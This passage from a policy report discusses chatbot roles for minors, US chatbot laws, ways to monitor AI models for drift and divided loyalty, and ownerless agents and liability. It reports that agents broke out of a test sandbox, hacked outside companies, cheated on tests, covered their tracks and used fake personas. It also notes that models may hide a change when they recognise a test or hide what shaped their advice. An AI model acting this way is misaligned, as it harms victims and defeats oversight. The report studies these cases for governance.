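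They propose that providers require minors to choose the chatbot's role at the start of a conversation. The role would then stay locked until the conversation ends. Each role would have its own duties. A tutor should correct mistakes and leave the work hard enough for the student to learn from it, and a companion should be honest about its limitations. A chatbot offering therapeutic support might require oversight by a licensed human, or count as a high-risk system. Providers could decide which roles are available at each age, and disable the companion role entirely for younger children.

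Suppose a 15-year-old chooses the tutor role for help with her calculus homework. The AI gives her hints and points out a sign error without giving her the answer. After twenty minutes she writes that she is going to fail and that nobody at school likes her. An ordinary chatbot might start comforting her and become her confidant by the end of the evening. Under the lock, the AI has to remain a tutor, but Zittrain and Joseph do not say how it should answer. It could acknowledge what she wrote, suggest talking to someone she trusts, and explain that anything beyond homework needs a new conversation. If she starts one, she may find that the companion role is disabled at her age and that therapeutic support is available only with a licensed human. If she mentions hurting herself, a crisis response has to override the lock, whatever role she chose.

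A good human tutor would not ignore her distress, so the rule has to allow some kindness without letting the relationship change. The proposal also leaves open whether a companion could use what she had told the tutor. If it could, the relationship would carry over from one role to the other, even though the lock is meant to keep them separate.

### Whether to ban companions for minors

Branch would go further and ban certain emotionally immersive companions for minors, as the law already does with tobacco and gambling. He cites a survey of more than a thousand American teenagers, 72% of whom had used AI companions at least once, and a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide. The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and never ended the conversations, even though OpenAI's monitoring had flagged his messages. Branch argues that the business model makes such harm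 likely, because a more attached user spends more time on the service, sees more advertising and is more willing to pay. If a ban proves politically impossible, he wants independent audits, greater liability and human crisis workers who can join a conversation.

Others in the same forum agreed. The founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy called for a federal ban on such companions for minors as a starting point. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, said the products were unsafe for anyone under 18.

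Zittrain and Joseph answer that blocking access entirely is also harmful. They argue that today's teenagers will need to be fluent with AI, and that a ban focuses on keeping some people away from bad chatbots when companies should be making reasonable ones. When California's governor vetoed *AB 1064* in 2025, he had similarly warned that its restrictions might unintentionally keep minors off conversational AI altogether.

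This is a good objection to banning all chatbots, but Branch proposes banning only one kind, and Zittrain and Joseph would themselves disable companions for younger users. Branch differs from them mainly over older teenagers and which chatbots to restrict. A general-purpose chatbot can act as a companion even if no one sells it as one, so a ban on companion products might miss it. A locked role could make the ban apply to what the chatbot does, if the lock works.

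### Detecting a change of role

Zittrain and Joseph do not explain how a provider would notice that a chatbot tutor had started acting as a friend. A single reply reveals little about the chatbot's role, because good tutors also praise hard work. A provider could have a second model read the conversation every few turns and judge which role the chatbot appears to be playing. To test this, the provider would need conversations that people had labelled, including some that shift gradually from algebra to a student's loneliness. It would have to report false alarms as well as missed cases, since a monitor that interrupted every encouraging remark would ruin the tutoring.

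A role can also weaken when the company updates the underlying model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to check for changes in a model's tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. The same AI judge rates the model before and after a change, so the judge's biases largely cancel out. In one test, researchers trained a small model on data that was up to three-quarters harmful. The model seemed unaffected when it reasoned before answering, but with reasoning switched off, its behaviour had shifted by 30 percentage points at the highest share of harmful data. A provider would therefore have to test its tutor with the settings children use, and even then the method would miss a model that recognised the test and hid the change.

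### US law in late 2026

States have moved faster than Congress. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July. The two broadest laws are California's *SB 1119* (2026), known as Adam's Law, and New York's *S. 9051--B* (2026). The governors signed them in September and October.

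| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Memory | Off by default for children; providers with effective safeguards may leave it on at 16 and 17 | No use of health or personal information from an earlier session or more than 12 hours old |
| Relationships | No claim to a special bond; no encouraging reliance for emotional support | No suggestion of a personal or professional relationship, or of authority over the user |
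| Default time limits | One hour per session, two hours a day | None |
| Enforcement | Independent audits; suits by public prosecutors and harmed children | Suits by the attorney general, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation |

Both laws cover more than products sold as companions. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect California's law to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because its definition depends on what a system can do. Providers in California must determine users' ages or apply the protections for children to everyone.

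The two states resolve Frazier and Joseph's dilemma about memory differently. California's default exempts information needed for a child's safety, so a chatbot could still remember a peanut allergy. On its face, New York's rule would stop a chatbot from using what a child had said about an allergy the week before. That rule protects privacy more strictly but would also recreate the dangerous lunch order.

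Neither law requires a child to choose a role for the chatbot. California's is close to Zittrain and Joseph's treatment of the therapist role, since it requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from diagnosing or treating a child unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. New York's could obstruct their proposal, because a chatbot that introduces itself as a child's tutor may be implying a professional relationship, which the law forbids. The law exempts systems that are offered solely for research or technical assistance and cannot respond on other topics. A dedicated homework tool might qualify, but a general chatbot with a menu of roles probably would not. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version would cover tutoring tools. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), an Associated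 Press story on ABC News, the policy analyst Justine Gluck said the law's broad wording left unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act in April 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, 2026). The bill would ban AI companions for minors, but civil liberties groups have criticised its language as too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. In June the House voted 267 to 117 to pass a package on children's online safety that included safeguards for minors who use chatbots. The package left out the general duty of care that senators wanted, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. A Senate committee later advanced its own four proposals, and Law360's *Senate Version Of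 Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicted a clash between the chambers.

### Loyalty to the user or the provider

An agent could keep accurate memories and stay in its role but still favour the company that made it. The Berkman Klein Center's loyalty project, which Joseph mentioned alongside its agency project, looks for changes in whether an LLM follows the user's instruction or one its provider trained into it. Joseph's profile on the center's website lists no publication from the project.

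Others have published tests of related questions. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* sets out an agent's duties, including spending limits and approved vendors, in a contract between the user, the provider and the agent, then checks the agent's behaviour in 47 scenarios. This can measure loyalty, but only against duties that are written down. Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents* likewise argues that a promise of loyalty in the terms of service is not enough, and that outsiders need ways to check how an agent makes its decisions.

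An agent's own explanation is a poor guide to what influenced its advice. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested whether models' advice to a chief executive shifts when the documents include a memo about the executive's pay. In one trial, the model calculated the effect on the bonus in its reasoning, but its explanation stressed execution risk and near-term returns. Some models resisted the memo's influence, and a change to the prompt cut the average effect across four models from 9.7 percentage points to 1.9.

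The researchers could detect this bias by adding and removing the memo. Joseph's problem is harder because a user cannot remove an instruction that was trained into a model. A provider could compare versions from before and after the training, but an outsider usually has only the final version. An outsider could still ask an agent to choose between two similar products, vary which one benefits the provider, and check whether the agent favors that one.

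A detector would also have to distinguish self-interest from legitimate limits. For example, Zittrain and Joseph's proposal requires an AI tutor to decline to become a lonely teenager's best friend, even though this puts its provider's wishes over its user's.

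## AI agents without a responsible owner: shutdown, identification and liability

Joseph expects that many AI agents will soon have no principal, meaning no person or organisation that they act for and that must answer for them. In his October 2026 interview with Farrar for Harvard Magazine, he argues that people should prepare to live alongside such agents.

### The case for coexistence

His argument runs roughly as follows:

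1. AI systems will keep becoming more capable.
2. People may collectively lose control of them. Competition rewards fast development at the expense of safety, and training a leading model is often less like building a machine than like steering the growth of an organism.
3. Agents will multiply, and many will act on their own without a principal.
4. People will therefore have to coexist with such agents, and should start working out how.

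Joseph thinks coexistence is possible, and finds it helpful to regard these agents as something like a new species.

The second step does not fully support the third, because losing control of something does not end anyone's responsibility for it. A driver whose brakes fail has lost control of the car, but an injured pedestrian can still sue the driver, the garage or the manufacturer. Jordi Weinstock, who teaches with Joseph, offers two further reasons in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), and credits Zittrain and Joseph with helping him expand the ideas. He expects some agents to sit under thousands of layers of other agents, so that nobody can connect a harm to a person. He expects others to keep running after they finish the task someone gave them, like stray dogs.

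Neither reason quite produces an agent without a principal. Weinstock himself notes that if your agent creates another agent, the law traditionally holds you responsible for both. A long chain of agents makes this hard to prove, but the first agent still has a principal. A forgotten agent also has an owner, who is probably still paying for its computing. The clearest case of an agent without a principal would be one that earned enough to pay its own bills after the person who started it had died or disappeared. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes something similar, a network of agents that earn money, write software and create more agents, but as a future possibility.

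### Agents as animals

Joseph, Zittrain and Weinstock compare living with such agents to domesticating animals. Weinstock says wolves domesticated themselves by waiting at the edge of the village and behaving well enough to be fed. He wants legal and other systems that similarly invite uncontrolled agents to follow human rules.

Joseph sees two limits to comparing agents to animals. People have moral intuitions about animals that they may not want to apply to agents. For example, someone who would hate to put down a healthy dog might hesitate to delete a dangerous program. People also tend to picture harm from an animal as a single violent act, such as a bite, but agents may do harm in swarms where each member poses little risk.

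Suppose 200,000 personal agents each book three restaurant tables every night and cancel two of them an hour before dinner. The restaurants lose money, but no owner meant any harm and no single cancellation is worth a lawsuit, so knowing who owns each agent would not help much.

### Why it may be hard to switch an agent off

Farrar asked Joseph why people could not just shut dangerous agents off. Joseph answered that someone has to trace the harm to a rogue agent, find the hardware it runs on and whoever is responsible for it, and have some way of forcing that hardware to shut down.

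An attempt to shut down an AI agent without a responsible owner can fail at several points. Investigators may be unable to trace the agent because its online activity can look like a person's or like ordinary software. They may be unable to find its hardware because it can run on many machines at once, or on machines rented anonymously. Even when they know where the hardware is, it may be in a country where they have no power to act.

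Police also face these problems when fighting cybercrime, and sometimes overcome them. Joseph's conditions show that nobody can count on shutting an agent down, which is a good reason to plan for a shutdown to fail. But people can often limit the damage without shutting the agent down. A bank can freeze a suspicious account and a website can block a visitor without knowing where the agent's hardware is.

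### Whom to sue

Weinstock began comparing AI systems to dogs eight years ago, in a reading group on self-driving cars. The version he has developed with Joseph and Zittrain sorts systems by how dangerous and how domesticated they are. Access to money, for instance, makes an agent much more dangerous. The examples below come from Weinstock's interview and Farrar's article.

| Type | Danger | Owner | Example | Whom a victim can sue |
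|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Clear | An Air Canada chatbot that offered a discount the airline did not want to honour | The owner |
| Pit bull | High | Clear | A system that decides which emergency patients to treat first | The owner, such as the hospital |
| Fox | Low | None | An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code | Usually nobody |
| Wolf | High | None | An agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet | Nobody |

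There are exceptions for foxes, which Farrar says include an open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified. Farrar notes that the model's creator could still be liable for deliberately sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness.

Weinstock uses "domesticated" to describe both an agent's tie to a responsible party and how far anyone can control it. But an agent can slip out of control while its owner remains easy to find, and an owner can exist but stay hidden. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), from a Berlin institute for internet research, recounts what appears to be Weinstock's fox, an agent that published a smear in February after a developer rejected its code. Someone presumably set that agent up, so its owner may be unknown rather than non-existent.

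The history also gives limited support for coexistence. According to Farrar, foxes were tolerated under medieval English law, but wolves were eliminated. If people cannot eliminate rogue agents, this is because of the practical problems with shutdown that Joseph describes, and the comparison with dogs adds little to that explanation.

### Did the rogue agents of 2026 have owners?

The interview opens with cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies broke out of test environments and hacked outside companies. Farrar's article on accountability presents the OpenAI case as one version of the wolf scenario.

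*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) summarises investigations into a July incident at OpenAI. The company was testing agents with reduced safeguards inside a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the outside world. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company, trying to cheat on the test and cover their tracks. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. OpenAI's report described agents that persisted with apparently impossible tasks and adopted one another's goals.

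This is strong evidence that a leading company can lose control of its agents, at least for a while. The Harvard computer scientist James Mickens draws a similar lesson in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), although he warns that the public cannot fully verify the companies' accounts. But the agents had a principal, OpenAI, which made the models, ran the test and chose the safeguards. With 700 attackers, it may be impossible to tell which agent did what, but a victim would not need to know, because OpenAI was responsible for all of them. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, accepts this and argues that the gap lies with agents that have no owner. Slabe's proposed criminal offence for companies whose agents cause preventable harm also requires a company to prosecute.

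In the other cases, too, someone had started the agents and could answer for them. Anthropic disclosed three intrusions from test environments that had not been sealed off because of a misunderstanding, and Meta reported an incident of its own. The UK's AI Security Institute said that agents in its own tests had created fake personas to gain improper access to real people and companies.

The interview also mentions Chinese-made agents that tried to get round websites' bot defences and used security credentials without authorisation. It does not identify who was running them. This is the only case it cites in which the principal is unclear, but that isn't evidence that the agents had no principal.

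The Anthropic case does support Joseph's argument about shutdown. Anthropic had not noticed three intrusions by its agents during tests until the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review its records. If a developer can overlook what its own agents did, outsiders will find it even harder to trace a harm to an agent they have never heard of.

### License plates and collars

Finding a hidden owner is a problem of identification, a theme of two workshops that Joseph co-organised in early 2026. He ran the first, on February 9, with Zittrain and Alex Pascal, the Berkman Klein Center's executive director. Participants discussed whether standards for identifying agents could come from industry, from regulation or from the kind of collaboration that produced the internet's protocols, according to the Center's *Towards an Internet Ecosystem for Sane Autonomous Agents* (2026). They also discussed what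 oversight would let people understand and supervise agents, and which technical tools to develop, including identifiers and controls on agency like Boddy and Joseph's sliders.

Joseph and Zittrain organised the second workshop, on March 9 and 10. The Berkman Klein Center's *Building the Infrastructure of the Agentic Age* (2026) says participants considered how closely to tether agents to their creators, and how much control those creators should have over an agent's autonomy and values. They also considered whether agents should have "license plates", and with how much anonymity, how existing law could handle unpredictable behaviour, and what to do about large teams of agents that might influence markets or democratic institutions. The Center reports that participants left with concrete ideas, but it does not list them or attribute any answer to Joseph.

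Anonymity is a matter of degree. Anyone can read a car's number plate, for example, but only a few authorities can look up the owner. An agent could similarly show each website a code, while a registry kept the owner's name and released it only under a court order. Someone could then have an agent compare divorce lawyers without giving every firm her name. But if the agent showed every site the same code, the sites could pool their records and perhaps work out who she was. A different code for each site would prevent that and still let the registry trace her, though the registry would be an attractive target for hackers and governments.

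The publications on Joseph's Berkman Klein Center profile as of May 2026 concern companions, memory and agency, and none makes a proposal on identification or liability. *Charter of the AI Forest*, a new paper by Seán Boddy and others, does. It is unclear whether Joseph is a co-author, because Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), which contains the abstract, names only Boddy. The paper, whose title refers to an English charter of 1217 on the royal forests, proposes giving every agent with an owner a "digital collar" with information about what the agent can do and who is responsible for it.

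Weinstock had described how such a collar might work. A bank's website could refuse any agent without one, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. This is more practical than shutdown in one respect, because the bank can keep an agent out without finding its hardware. But it protects only sites that check for collars, and the October reports of agents using unauthorised credentials suggest that stolen collars would be a problem from the start.

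A collar also has to attach to an identifiable agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that AIs have no bodies and can copy, split, merge and vanish. Even today, what looks like one agent is often several instances running on different models. The designers of a collar would have to decide whether a copy inherits it, and whose collar counts when two agents with different owners together cause harm.

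### Incorporating agents without owners

Boddy and colleagues propose a form of incorporation for agents with no identifiable principal. Such an agent would get its own legal identity, and would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network, so that victims could collect compensation. They suggest that wild agents might choose to incorporate, because they would otherwise have little access. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) also uses the corporation as its model. It notes that nobody could once name the responsible party in some sprawling enterprises, and that the legal solution was to create a registered entity that had assets and could be sued.

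For this to work, websites and networks would have to exclude unregistered agents quite effectively. The agent would also need goals that access would help it achieve, and enough foresight to recognize that. A stray agent that keeps repeating an old task would probably never apply. The idea also conflicts somewhat with Weinstock's view that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. Insuring the agent would be safer than giving it assets, but an insurer would have to be willing to cover an agent that nobody controls.

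A more serious objection is that reserving incorporation for agents without an identifiable principal, as Boddy and colleagues do, could give some principals a reason not to be identified. Suppose a firm hides its connection to a risky agent, which then incorporates with $10,000 in assets and causes $1 million of damage. The victims may recover only the $10,000. An essay in Undark (2026) calls the general danger "responsibility laundering", in which people escape blame by saying that the bot did it. High compulsory insurance and heavy penalties for concealment would reduce the incentive to hide ownership.

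In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) reject any form of legal personhood for AI, including corporate personhood, as unjustified and disastrous. Their recommendations include registration and control by natural persons, which is closer to the collar than to incorporation.

### Governing AI like other technology

Pascal, who works with Joseph and co-organised the February workshop, takes a different approach. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert*, he asks why AI should be treated differently from other products on usefulness, harm and safety. He wants policymakers to focus less on kinds of systems and more on the incentives, oversight and accountability of those who develop and use them. He also says governments should not passively accept that superhuman AI is inevitable. This conflicts with the tone of Joseph's argument that people "will have to coexist" with agents beyond their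 control.

Pascal says he too is concerned about truly autonomous agents. He hopes the Hugging Face attack was a wake-up call, and he reports that the Center is working on how society could deal with such agents. His approach is meant to prevent them, and Joseph's is meant to prepare for those that appear anyway. A government could do both, though planning to coexist with autonomous agents might weaken the pressure on companies to prevent them.

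Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to the species comparison well before Joseph's interview. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they class AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without anyone needing to regard them as a separate species. In *AI dog collars* (2026), the statistics blogger Kaiser Fung makes a related point about Farrar's article. Farrar had written that nobody at New York's City Hall programmed its chatbot to give false legal advice, and Fung replies that somebody at the vendor did write the model. He adds that its errors are in one sense like those of a model that approves credit cards, which also makes mistakes at a measurable rate.

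Several legal writers think existing law can solve much of the problem. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that humans remain accountable when an agent acts autonomously, and notes that courts already have ways of dividing liability. Under joint and several liability, for example, a victim can collect the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, who then settle the shares among themselves. This would help with Weinstock's long chains of agents, provided the victim could identify at least one of the people involved. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford paper that likewise argues that autonomy alone should not create a gap in responsibility.

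Companies have an interest in avoiding liability for their AI systems. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, recall that Character.AI tried to have a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide dismissed by claiming that its chatbot was a service not covered by product liability law and that the chatbot's words were protected speech. A federal judge accepted neither claim in 2025. Stanger and Schneier insist that people must be held responsible for the machines they build. If defendants adopted the idea that agents are a new species, that could become harder, even though Joseph's purpose is to prepare for harm and not to excuse anyone.

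However, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that important gaps remain in the law, especially for model developers. One way to narrow them would be to make the developer liable by default when nobody can find another principal. People harmed by an ownerless agent would then have someone to sue, and developers would have a reason to make their agents traceable.

Such a rule would be easiest to justify for a company that runs its models on its own servers and can see what they do. It would be much harsher on developers of open models, who cannot recall or monitor the copies and might stop releasing models. It would also do nothing to stop an agent that was still running, or to address models already in circulation whose developers had gone out of business.
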